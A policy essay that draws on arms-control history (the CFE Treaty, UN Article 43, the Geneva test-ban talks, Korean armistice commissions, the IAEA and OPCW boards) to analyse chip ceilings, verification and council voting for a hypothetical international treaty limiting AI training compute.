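By 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had faced each other in Europe for 35 years. The eastern side had many more tanks, and Western governments feared an attack at short notice. That November the members of both alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which sorts them into two groups according to the alliance they had joined, as the official text from the UK Foreign Office (1993) shows. The version on the website of the OSCE, the European security organisation, gives totals for the two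 groups together. Halved, they allow each group 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. (The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) gives 36,000 armoured vehicles per group, which does not fit the treaty's total of 60,000.)

The preamble in Valka.cz's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* calls for a stable balance at lower levels and makes removing the capability for surprise attack a high priority. An army usually needs a large local advantage to break through a prepared defence, so two forces of equal size can each defend, but neither can count on a successful attack. The treaty also barred any single country from holding more than about a third of the combined total, or 13,300 tanks, which left the Soviet Union with at most two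 thirds of the eastern allowance.

Equal ceilings required very unequal cuts. According to the encyclopaedia article *CFE Treaty*, the treaty's main effect was a steep reduction in Soviet forces, while NATO's changed little, an outcome that would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been almost over. Under a common ceiling on AI chips, the United States would have to make the steep cuts. If it had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million (round numbers not far from the published shares), a ceiling of 2 million would require the United States to give up four fifths of its stock and China none. Congress seems unlikely to accept that while the rivalry continues.

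The division into two groups soon stopped making sense. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, and by 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were NATO members whose tanks still counted against the eastern ceiling. An agreement to adapt the treaty, citing "fundamental changes" in Europe, would have replaced the group ceilings with national ones, but it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

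### A common force in 1947

The 1947 dispute was about forces that states would give to an international body, whereas the treaties of 1922 and 1990 limited the forces they could keep. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members are to make troops available to the Security Council. Officers from the five permanent members reported draft principles for such a force in April 1947, but could not agree on what each country should supply. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a digest of practice under the Charter, prints both positions. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted "comparable" overall contributions that could differ widely in their land, sea and air components. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in both overall strength and composition, with the same number of land, sea and air forces from each country.

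Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, defended this version on 6 June at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Thirty-Ninth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the Charter gave the five powers the same responsibility for peace and equal rights in deciding how to keep it, so none should have a preferential position in the force. Under the "comparable" formula, one country could supply mostly aircraft and another mostly infantry. He warned that powerful states might then use the force for their own ends.

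The Soviet rule would have let the weakest member in each category set the limit for all five. The Harvard Crimson's news round-up *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State* reported that on 30 June American officers estimated the force needed 3,800 warplanes, 20 divisions, three battleships and six carriers. China and the Soviet Union had no aircraft carriers, so strict equality would have meant no carriers from anyone. Gromyko had already argued that, with Germany and Japan beaten, a fairly small force would do, and weaker powers could contribute an equal part of it. A country that still could not keep up could ask the Council for an exception, but any of the five could veto the request.

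The Soviet delegation accepted two articles on the overall size of the force only on condition that the other powers accepted equal contributions. The Council stopped discussing the report after 15 July, and no state has ever signed an agreement under Article 43. All five powers already had equal seats and an equal veto, but this did nothing to resolve the dispute over contributions. An AI inspectorate would need chip engineers, cryptographers and secure buildings from different members, so demanding identical contributions would make even less sense.

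### A thousand hidden chips

The strictest published limit on training is in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning all new runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. If 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed (their utilisation), a run of that size takes

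$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

The length of the run does not depend on how many other chips the owner or its rival has. A thousand chips are 0.01 per cent of a stock of 10 million, 0.05 per cent of 2 million and 10 per cent of a small state's 10,000, but the run takes 29 days in every case. An alliance that hid 0.01 per cent of its permitted tanks in 1990 would have hidden two, too few to worry anyone.

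The hidden cluster would also be fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million. They would draw 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier for the data centre in Malaysia. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) review ten ways of catching forbidden runs and data centres. They warn that measuring electricity use may reveal only large violations, so a cluster of this size could easily escape detection by that method.

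How much this matters depends on the threshold. The same 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a government that considers only runs of that size dangerous can worry less about very small clusters. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they note that many near-frontier models are only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which the hidden chips could match in 117 days.

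Nuclear inspectors already work with absolute amounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might need, and applies that figure to every country regardless of how much plutonium its neighbours have. The equivalent for AI is the number of chips a state can use without inspection. MIRI's draft would set this number very low by banning any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At that limit, reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP would take five years.

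Cutting a state's stock from 10 million chips to 2 million would not reduce the danger from 1,000 hidden chips. Negotiators should therefore settle how much unmonitored capacity each party may have before they argue about shares of the world total.

### How far chips differ from weapons

Unlike warships and tanks, which states own, most AI chips belong to companies, so inspectors would have to start from company records. Privately owned chips still count in the balance between states, because a government can order a company to drop its customers and work on a national project. How much they count depends on how fast the government can take them over. A government that could take over only a fifth of 10 million private chips in the first months of a crisis would be level with one that directly controlled 2 million.

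Remote use makes it harder to decide which country a chip should count towards. The 1990 treaty counted weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of them east of the Urals before signing. Bringing them back would have taken many trains, which satellites could have seen. A developer can switch to chips in another country by logging in, as in the Malaysian data centre example. Rented chips are unreliable in a crisis, though, because the host government can cut the power or the connection. Remote use is therefore a bigger problem for detecting secret runs than for judging who would win an open race.

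Chips are also easier to split up than a fleet. A navy with 15 battleships would have to conceal an entire battleship to hide 7 per cent of its strength. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A cheat could even try to assemble the 1,000 chips from 63 groups of 16, each within the limit in MIRI's draft.

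Splitting a training run slows it, because the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters, and slow connections leave them waiting. If splitting cut utilisation from 40 to 10 per cent, the 29-day run would take 117 days. A treaty could deliberately increase this delay. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough to answer customers' questions but too slow to train efficiently with other groups. They think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need to be able to visit and monitor the chips.

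Hidden AI chips would remain useful after better ones appeared, so fast obsolescence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The 1922 treaty let a navy replace a capital ship after 20 years, whereas the world's stock of AI chips has been growing more than threefold a year, so any ratio based on chip numbers would quickly become outdated. But while a battleship becomes obsolete when it has to fight a better one, a hidden H100 that still worked in 2031 would finish a calculation as quickly as it does today. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep raising the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute. Old chips could therefore become more dangerous than they were when new. If those improvements halved the compute needed for some dangerous capability, 500 hidden chips could reach it in 29 days.

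Supply was also concentrated in 1922, when few countries could build a battleship. The main naval powers built their own, however, whereas most of today's leading AI developers rely on chips made in Taiwan. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips along the supply chain, which they expect to work better than searching for secret data centres. But a registry that lost track of 1 per cent of chips, as in the earlier example, would be far too loose. To miss fewer than 1,000, it would have to account for 99.994 per cent of the world's stock, a much higher accuracy than the inspectors of 1990 needed for tanks.

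The most helpful difference is that computers can keep checkable records of their own work. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors check it, for instance by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 702,000 chip-hours. A site with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would have to account for more than 98 per cent of them to rule out such a run. Under the imaginary treaty's ceiling of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a forbidden run would need 105 million chip-hours, and the site could not complete one in a month even if it accounted for none of its chip-hours.

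Inspectors could never get this kind of evidence from tanks, and they can't yet get it from chips either. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first, and the two powers have no data centre they both trust. Wasil and colleagues add that inspections will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised runs. Even perfect logs would cover only the chips inspectors know about.

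### After an agreement collapses

Suppose now that the treaty fails, and that State A has 10 million H100-equivalents while its rival, State B, has 2 million. Each puts all its chips into a single run of $10^{28}$ FLOP, about 67 times the imaginary treaty's ceiling. At 40 per cent utilisation,

$$t_A = \frac{10^{28}}{10^{7} \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

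and

$$t_B = \frac{10^{28}}{(2 \times 10^{6}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400} \approx 146\ \text{days}.$$

State A finishes 117 days ahead. The lead grows in proportion to the size of the run, from 12 days for $10^{27}$ FLOP to more than three years for $10^{29}$. In practice, neither state could use every chip, because many would be too far apart or too poorly connected. If each could use a quarter, the runs would take 117 and 585 days. State A's lead would grow to 468 days, but the ratio would stay at five to one.

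The imbalance also affects how quickly each side needs a warning. If State B secretly restarted training, State A could take 117 days to notice and still finish at the same time. If State A restarted first, it would finish in 29 days, and State B would have completed only a fifth of its own run by then, even if it had responded immediately. On these figures, China has more to fear from slow inspections than the United States does, although people usually think of inspections as an American demand.

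Equal stocks would remove the lead, but their size matters too. With 10 million chips each, both states would finish in 29 days, and other governments would have only that long to stop them. With 2 million each, other governments would have almost five months. The 1990 treaty likewise set equal ceilings and lowered the overall level of forces.

The value of a 117-day lead would depend on what the new model could do. If it were only somewhat better at writing software, State B could wait. If it could speed up the development of its own successors or disable State B's data centres, State B might never catch up. By comparison, Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone today, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up.

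### When everyone obeys

Balance can matter even if every state complies, because a common cap can preserve one state's lead. Suppose that State A's best model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train and State B's took $10^{26}$ when a ceiling of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ comes into force. State B may then train a model with up to 50% more compute than its current one, but never with as much as State A used for its best model, which State A can keep using. The Washington ratios had a similar effect, since American negotiators based them on the fleets that existed in 1921.

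American critics could make the opposite complaint. Scher and colleagues say one cost of their own agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both complaints can be right, since a cap preserves the lead a state has when it takes effect but stops the state from extending that lead with more chips. Better algorithms would give State B another way to catch up, but MIRI's draft also restricts research into them.

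The other problem is the compute that runs finished models. For each token, a finished model needs only the two FLOP per parameter that go into prediction, or $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP with one trillion parameters. Producing text usually makes poorer use of chips than training does. At 10 per cent of peak speed, a stock of H100-equivalents would produce

$$\frac{(9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.1}{2 \times 10^{12}} \approx 49$$

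tokens a second per chip. If that is the output of one AI worker, State A could run 10 million workers and State B 2 million. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the ratio of five to one does not depend on it. State A could use its workers to write software, do research or look for weaknesses in State B's networks, all without breaking a rule on training. State B's workers would be trying to find and repair the same weaknesses first. Here the two sides' compute does compete directly, rather as fleets did, and the comparison with the rival matters every day.

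This is a serious reason for a country with fewer chips to reject a treaty that limits only training. An equal ceiling on all chips would address it, but would require that four-fifths cut for the United States. It would also take chips away from hospitals and businesses, and leave the 1,000 hidden chips in place. A narrower remedy would be to let State B train one model as large as State A's, but that would allow another run of the size the treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty could instead require State A to retire its model, but inspectors could hardly prove that no copy remained. Giving State B paid access to the model would be easier, though State A could withdraw it in a dispute.

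Limits on connections between chips look more promising for the race after a collapse. If both states kept their chips in small groups with slow outside links, each would have to rebuild its networks before starting a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP. If rebuilding took 100 days, State A would finish on day 129 and State B on day 246. The lead would still be 117 days, but State B and everyone else would have more than four times as long to respond before State A finished. The lead might shrink, since State A would have five times as many chips to reconnect. Companies could still use most of their chips to serve customers under such limits.

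### Holdings and seats

Balancing how many chips each side holds is separate from balancing the seats on the body that decides what an inspection showed. Arms treaties have often had one balance without the other. The CFE Treaty allowed each group the same number of tanks, but 16 of its 22 signatories were in NATO and six were in the Warsaw Pact. This imbalance did little harm in the treaty's consultative group because the group worked by consensus. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave its five members unequal fleets, but any of them could end the treaty for all five by giving notice.

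MIRI's draft gives the United States and China equal seats on an initial executive council, although their chip holdings are unequal. The council could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues justify the pairing by the two countries' influence and the need for a small group that can change the agreement quickly, without claiming that the two have equal stocks of chips.

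With an equal seat, China could dispute a finding about an American data centre or press for a closer look, but if the treaty collapsed, its own training run would still take 146 days. If the treaty instead cut the American stock to 2 million chips, China would be level with the United States in a race after a collapse, but it might have no say in whether 30 days of undeclared activity at an American site counted as training. A government could reasonably want both the equal seat and the cut in chips.

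A state might also accept a smaller force in exchange for security of another kind, as Japan did when it accepted fewer ships in return for fewer hostile bases. China might accept a smaller stock of chips if it had equal standing on the council and received fast alerts from American data centres. The United States might also prefer that trade, since an extra seat for China would not reduce its own stock of chips.

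## Giving rival powers equal seats

If the United States and China had one seat each on a council of two, or equal blocs on a larger one, neither could outvote the other with only its allies' support. Both governments would find that easier to defend at home. A US president seeking the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve a treaty would not have to explain why a Chinese-led majority could order an American company to stop work. Xi could present the body as an arrangement between equals. Negotiators would also avoid arguing about how to measure power, including whether to count chips by location, owner or user.

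Washington and Moscow relied on two-country commissions for decades. Equal seats protected each side from the other's decisions but gave neither a way to make the other attend. START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission of diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both countries. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the commission usually met several times a year, kept its proceedings confidential, decided by consensus and helped settle disputes about compliance. Its successor under the New START treaty stopped meeting after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

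### The Geneva Control Commission

If a council includes members other than the two rivals, someone has to decide which side each of them supports. American, British and Soviet diplomats spent more than two years on that problem in Geneva, where they met 353 times between October 1958 and January 1962 to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs the talks from the conference records and interviews with participants. Under the Western plan, a Control Commission would direct 160 to 170 listening posts around the world with about 10,000 staff, more than twice as many as the UN Secretariat had.

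The Soviet Union at first wanted the three nuclear powers to control the commission. Its plan of December 1958, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva*, required all three to agree on every important decision and divided the headquarters staff equally between "the two sides". If the three disagreed, the commission would only inform the treaty's members and the UN Security Council.

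By Christmas the three had agreed on a commission of seven. The three would have permanent seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other four for two-year terms. Because two of the three permanent members were Western, the Soviet Union wanted the elected four to include two of its allies, one Western ally and one neutral. The Western powers proposed one ally for each side and two neutrals. They argued that the seats should reflect how the world's states were aligned, and that no single neutral should bear so much of the responsibility for decisions.

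Jacobson and Stein think each side was really trying to maximise its own influence, and the arithmetic supports their view. The table assumes that each bloc votes together and that a simple majority decides.

| Seats (West–East–neutral) | Votes needed | Neutrals the West needs | Neutrals the East needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2–2, Western proposal | 4 of 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–3–1, Soviet proposal | 4 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
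| 4–4–3, agreed in April 1961 | 6 of 11 | 2 | 2 |

One seat could also decide who controlled the budget. In December 1959 the Soviet Union offered to let a two-thirds majority approve the budget if the commission had three Western members, three eastern members and one neutral. A two-thirds majority of seven members is five votes, so the three eastern members could have blocked any budget. Under the Western proposal of three Western, two eastern and two neutral members, the West and the neutrals would have had the five votes needed to pass a budget without the eastern members.

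The Kennedy administration gave up the Western advantage in the spring of 1961 by proposing eleven members, with four seats for each side and three for neutrals. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, had mentioned those numbers in passing the previous June, and he accepted them on 7 April. Each side now needed the support of two neutrals to win a vote.

The West and two neutrals could still outvote the Soviet bloc by six to four, with one abstention. The Soviet Union had asked for vetoes as well as seats, and by 1961 the Western powers had conceded several, including vetoes over the choice of chief executive and the size of the annual budget.

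### The three-person administration

By the time the two sides agreed on the commission's seats, they were quarrelling about who would run the organisation's daily work. They had earlier settled on a single Administrator, probably from a neutral country, with five deputies, one neutral and two from each side. On 21 March 1961, before the Western delegates could present their new proposals, Tsarapkin demanded a three-member Administrative Council instead, with one member for the Soviet Union and its allies, one for the Western powers and theirs, and one for the neutral states. People called the idea the troika, after a Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

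John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, took Tsarapkin's formula to mean that the organisation could do nothing unless all three members agreed. He wrote in a memorandum, included in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, that this would nullify any independent inspection. Tsarapkin said only that the three would "act in agreement", and Jacobson and Stein report that he never explained whether they would vote. It is hard to see how his formula could have worked without unanimity. If unanimity was required, the Soviet member could have held up the staff's work even after a majority of the commission had approved it.

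Moscow distrusted single executives largely because it thought the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, had worked against it in the Congo. Time's *The Three Horses* traces the troika to Khrushchev's demand in September 1960 that three secretaries run the UN Secretariat. In April 1961 he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men", according to a newspaper article in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

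Dean, the chief American negotiator, was unsure whether the Soviet proposal was serious. His *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24* lists five possible motives, including delay, a pretext for ending the talks, and embarrassment at having accepted one administrator in Geneva while opposing one at the UN. He planned to answer that equal seats on the commission already gave the Soviet Union all the protection it needed. That answer was weaker than he thought, because the commission would see mostly the evidence its staff collected. A veto over the Administrator's appointment would not have helped if the Administrator changed his views in office, and the Soviet Union had already voted for Hammarskjöld at the UN before turning against him.

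To remedy that, the United States proposed on 30 August that any seven of the eleven commission members could dismiss the Administrator. The four eastern members could then have removed him with the support of all three neutrals. That same evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and the negotiators never discussed the offer. The partial test ban of 1963 created no control organisation.

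Jacobson and Stein judge that by mid-1960 the organisation's structure was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty, so the collapse is weak evidence against parity. It also isn't evidence that parity can work, because the Control Commission never had to decide a case.

### Two and two in Korea

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to decide cases with four members and nobody to break a tie. The Korean armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons than they were replacing, and the commission was to check that they complied. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The North Korean and Chinese commanders had also proposed the Soviet Union, but withdrew that proposal when the UN Command dropped Norway.

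The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia therefore qualified, although both had communist governments allied to Moscow. Inspection teams were stationed at five ports of entry on each side. Half of each team's officers came from Poland and Czechoslovakia and half from Sweden and Switzerland, so a disagreement within a team could remain unresolved all the way up to the commission. The Swedes and Swiss complained that in the north they could check little beyond the shipments the authorities chose to declare. In the south, the teams saw much more because most supplies came through a few large ports.

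The UN Command concluded that the inspections restrained only its own side. South Korea's government regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak officers as spies, and in August 1955 crowds demonstrated outside the inspection teams' compounds. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the south. Within weeks the teams left both the south and the north, less than three years after they started. In June 1957 the command also renounced the limit on new weapons.

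The armistice also set up a Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission to deal with prisoners who refused to go home. It had the same four countries plus India as a fifth member, and it decided by majority vote. India's role as chairman and umpire brought it into conflict with South Korea, which would not let Indian troops set foot on its territory, so the Americans flew the troops by helicopter from their ships to the demilitarised zone. The commission still finished its work, and in January 1954 its Indian chairman returned the remaining prisoners to their former captors over communist objections.

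The choice of members also became a problem after the Cold War, when North Korea was no longer friendly with the countries its side had chosen. North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, though the supervisory commission still exists.

### One disputed finding, two members

The earlier example of a disputed training run can show how these choices would work for AI. The developer declared 70 days of training, and the inspectorate found that the run had lasted 100. In this version, the data centre is in the United States. The developer admits to some extra training but says it stopped on day 85, and that the chips spent the last 15 days answering customers' questions. The stopping date decides the case because the run would reach the imaginary treaty's ceiling on day 88. The inspectors are 85 per cent sure that training continued past that day.

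On a council of two, China could vote to uphold a finding against an American developer while the United States votes against it. If a tie defeats a motion, the developer may carry on, and China can later protect one of its own developers in the same way. The old Soviet plan suggests sending a deadlocked finding to every party, along with both members' opinions. Other governments could then draw their own conclusions, and a data-centre company in a third country might refuse the developer's business.

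Another option is to reverse the default, so that a finding stands unless both members vote to reject it. The World Trade Organization has treated rulings on trade disputes this way since 1995, so the losing country cannot block a ruling alone. The United States stopped the process another way, by refusing to approve new judges for the organisation's appeals body, which from December 2019 had too few to hear new cases. On an AI council, the same default would move the decision from the two governments to the inspectorate, and the governments would probably then fight over who led it, as they did in Geneva.

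A casting vote for the chair is simple but works badly with two members. If the chair alternated every month, the United States would only need to delay the vote until its turn came. Arbitrators use a better method. Each side names one person, and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree, an outsider named in the treaty chooses. Such a panel could decide whether training continued past day 88 and leave the two governments to negotiate what to do next. Both governments are more likely to trust a third person with one question about computer logs than with a decision to shut down a leading company's project.

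### The same finding with seven members

Suppose instead that the council has seven members: the United States and an ally, China and a partner, and three neutrals. A decision needs four votes. China and its partner vote to uphold the finding, the Americans and their ally vote against, and the result depends on whether at least two of the neutrals believe the inspectors. If each has a probability $p$ of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that the finding survives is

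$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is 78 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a council with a single neutral, because one neutral's mistake matters less when there are three. The improvement disappears if one of the three is not really neutral. If one always votes with Washington, both others must believe the inspectors, and the probability falls to 49 per cent. If one always votes with Beijing, it rises to 91 per cent.

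A body with an odd number of members can still tie. If one neutral abstains and the other two split, the vote is three against three. Requiring four votes in favour would prevent a deadlock, but it would also make an abstention count as a vote for the accused. A neutral afraid of the United States could then protect the American developer without publicly taking its side.

The allies' votes are less predictable than they look. Tsarapkin counted Britain as a Western vote, but British negotiators in Geneva sometimes made their own proposals, especially in 1960, with their government's backing. If America's ally accepted the inspectors' evidence, one neutral vote would be enough to uphold the finding. Washington could avoid this by holding both votes itself, but it would then lose an ally's support when it needed to defend a decision abroad. China might prefer to hold both of its votes anyway,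 because its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea and its most obvious partner, Russia, has its own interests.

A seven-member body can reach decisions that a two-member body cannot, but it gives up part of what made parity attractive. If the United States disputes the inspectors' findings and all three neutral members believe them, the United States loses by five votes to two. A president could still tell the Senate that China and its partner could never outvote the United States by themselves, but not that the United States could never be outvoted.

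### Finding three neutrals

The Korean test would be useless for AI. Its nearest equivalent, admitting any state that trains no frontier models, would let in both close American allies and countries that depend on China. A test based on alliances would exclude Japan and Australia and, read strictly, Brazil, which still belongs to a 1947 defence treaty with the United States. Western delegates in Geneva raised similar objections when the Soviet Union wanted fixed quotas of western, eastern and uncommitted staff, saying that some countries would fit none of the categories and that alignments changed.

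Dependence on chips is a more relevant test, but few states could pass it. India stayed out of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, but its national computing programme runs on American-designed chips, as do the largest data centres in the Gulf. A country without this dependence would probably have too small an AI industry to supply people who could judge a dispute about training logs.

A neutral country could face severe pressure. It would lose most of its share of the world's compute after a year without new chips, and a company that provides its model over the internet can cut off a country within hours. Models that anyone can download, as many Chinese ones are, give their makers less leverage because a government can keep running its copy.

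States that depend on both sides may therefore be better candidates than states that claim to depend on neither. South Africa and Kazakhstan have ties to each side, but if Washington acts on its draft threat to expel WAICO members from Pax Silica, Kazakhstan would have to choose between them before it cast a vote. The treaty could help by guaranteeing council members' chip supplies during their terms and for a year or two afterwards, although a supplier could still find another reason for a late delivery. Secret ballots would offer limited protection because, with only three neutrals, Washington could infer from a five-to-two result how all of them had voted.

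How the neutral members are chosen also matters. In Korea each side picked its own "neutrals" and got two partisans. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which took over the test-ban talks in March 1962, did better. It had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned countries, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. United Nations (1962) records show that Washington and Moscow agreed on the whole list, which included India, Sweden, Nigeria and Mexico, before the General Assembly endorsed it. But the committee only negotiated, so its non-aligned members never had to rule that either superpower had cheated.

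Under joint selection, either rival can keep the neutral seats empty by refusing every name, which would leave the council split two against two. Arbitrators avoid this with strike lists. Here, the conference of all parties could nominate nine states, and the United States and China would each remove three. At least three would remain, and neither rival would have chosen them. Replacing one of the three each year would limit the damage if a member turned out to be controlled by another government.

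### The states left out

Many governments will object to a council built around two rivals because it excludes nearly every other country. A dangerous model could harm people in countries that had no part in the decision to allow it. If American and Chinese developers both exceeded the ceiling, the two members could also vote to overlook both violations, and no other state could stop them.

One reply is that the two governments control most of what would be inspected, so a body they refused to join could verify very little. That justifies giving them some of the seats, but not all. Another reply is that other states would have a voice in the conference of all parties. The conference planned in Geneva would have elected the non-permanent members, approved the budget and discussed anything within the treaty's scope. Jacobson and Stein nevertheless call its powers minimal, and a conference that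 met once a year would be of little use during a 100-day training run.

The neutral seats are a better reply. On the council of seven, the three neutral states would decide every dispute that divided the two blocs, which is more influence than most countries have in any security organisation. Most states would still have no vote, but a rotating seat would give them a reason to stay in the treaty. Countries with a direct interest in a case could also take part without a vote, as the UN Charter allows in the Security Council. If a disputed data centre were in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could respond to the inspectors' evidence in person.

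States outside the rival blocs do not seem to value a share of power for its own sake. The troika would have given neutral states a third of the administration, yet Time reported in 1961 that surprisingly few of them supported it, having seen how the Soviet Union used its vetoes. Time was an American magazine writing at the height of the Cold War and may have been biased, but its account suggests that these states cared more about whether the body could act than about how much of it they controlled.

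None of these replies addresses the risk of collusion on a council of two. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting any party demand a recorded vote on a finding and by requiring the inspectorate to send its conclusions to all parties before the council meets. The United States and China could still excuse each other, but the countries that make their chips and host their data centres would know.

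## Weighting seats and votes by compute, money or technical standing

A government with 10 million chips might object to having no more say than one with 2 million. Most inspections would take place in its data centres, it would probably pay the largest share of the budget, and its companies would lose the most business if the council halted a training run. Other organisations have responded to similar objections by reserving seats for the members that matter most to their work, or by giving members different numbers of votes. Wasil and colleagues found that security agreements often give extra power to technically advanced states while trying to represent every region.

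### The "most advanced" members of the IAEA

Every member of the IAEA's 35-seat board has one vote, but members get their seats in two ways. Under the statute on the IAEA website, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" each year. The statute divides the world into eight regions, and the board also designates the most advanced member from each region that has none of the ten, which in practice brings the number to 13. The General Conference, where all the agency's members vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Most regions have a fixed number of these seats, such as five for Latin America and four for Africa. An elected member cannot win the same kind of seat for the following term, but the board can designate the same country every year.

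Most decisions of the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors need a simple majority, which is 18 votes if every member votes. The 22 elected members can reach that without the 13 designated members, who would need five elected members to join them. The budget needs two thirds, or 24 votes, which the elected members cannot reach on their own. The eleven states elected in September 2025 included Saudi Arabia, Peru and Togo (IAEA, 2025). Togo's vote counts as much as that of the United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

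A reserved seat therefore guarantees a voice but does not protect its holder from being outvoted. The Soviet Union was a designated member from the start but still objected to the board's makeup. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the board drawn from the agency's archives, reports that in February 1961, a month before Tsarapkin demanded the troika in Geneva, Soviet delegates wanted to split the board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In April they complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority".

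The statute doesn't say how to measure "most advanced". When twelve countries negotiated the text in 1956, Egypt argued that any country claiming a seat on that ground should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading supplier of nuclear raw materials, thought producers were entitled to seats, and it got part of what it wanted. The original statute set aside two rotating seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one for a supplier of technical assistance. The members abolished all three in 1973. An AI treaty that reserved seats by name for today's chipmaking countries could become outdated just as quickly.

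### Looking for a formula

The closest precedent for giving seats according to compute is Spain's 1982 proposal to the IAEA. It would have designated the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity for seats, using figures that the agency had verified. The number of seats would have grown with the agency's membership. Spain calculated that 20 countries would qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. It kept revising the plan, but the members never adopted it. Chile objected that Latin America's share would fall, and the Soviet Union saw no reason for such a radical change.

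In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing the board's seats: by the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of raw materials, and contributions to the budget. In its report, the group wrote of the "futility" of relying on any single factor. Combining several factors was no easier. According to Mayhew, an expert group that began work in 1995 won a fair amount of support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much each should count.

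China's seat caused no such trouble. When China joined the agency in 1984, the board unanimously recommended an extra designated seat without discussion. China took the seat that year, six years before the amendment came into force. The members found it easier to agree that China belonged on the board than to agree on a rule that would qualify it. Negotiators of an AI treaty may find the same, and could save a good deal of time by naming the United States and China in the text.

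Naming every council member in the treaty would be a mistake, because membership rules in a treaty are hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an expansion of its board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected, which takes effect only when two thirds of members have formally accepted it. By 2025, 68 had done so, but the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 as more states joined. The board had 23 of the agency's 60 members in 1957, or 38 per cent, and now has about 19 per cent. The expansion also requires a list that puts every member in a region, and no such list exists. Twelve members belong to no region, so they cannot stand for election. The world's stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year, so an AI council should be able to revise at least some of its seats without a treaty amendment.

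### Chemical industry seats

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Article VIII*, every party is a member of the OPCW and cannot lose its membership. A 41-member Executive Council, elected for two-year terms, supervises the staff. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists geography, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests as considerations for choosing the council. All OPCW members also have the right to serve on it in rotation.

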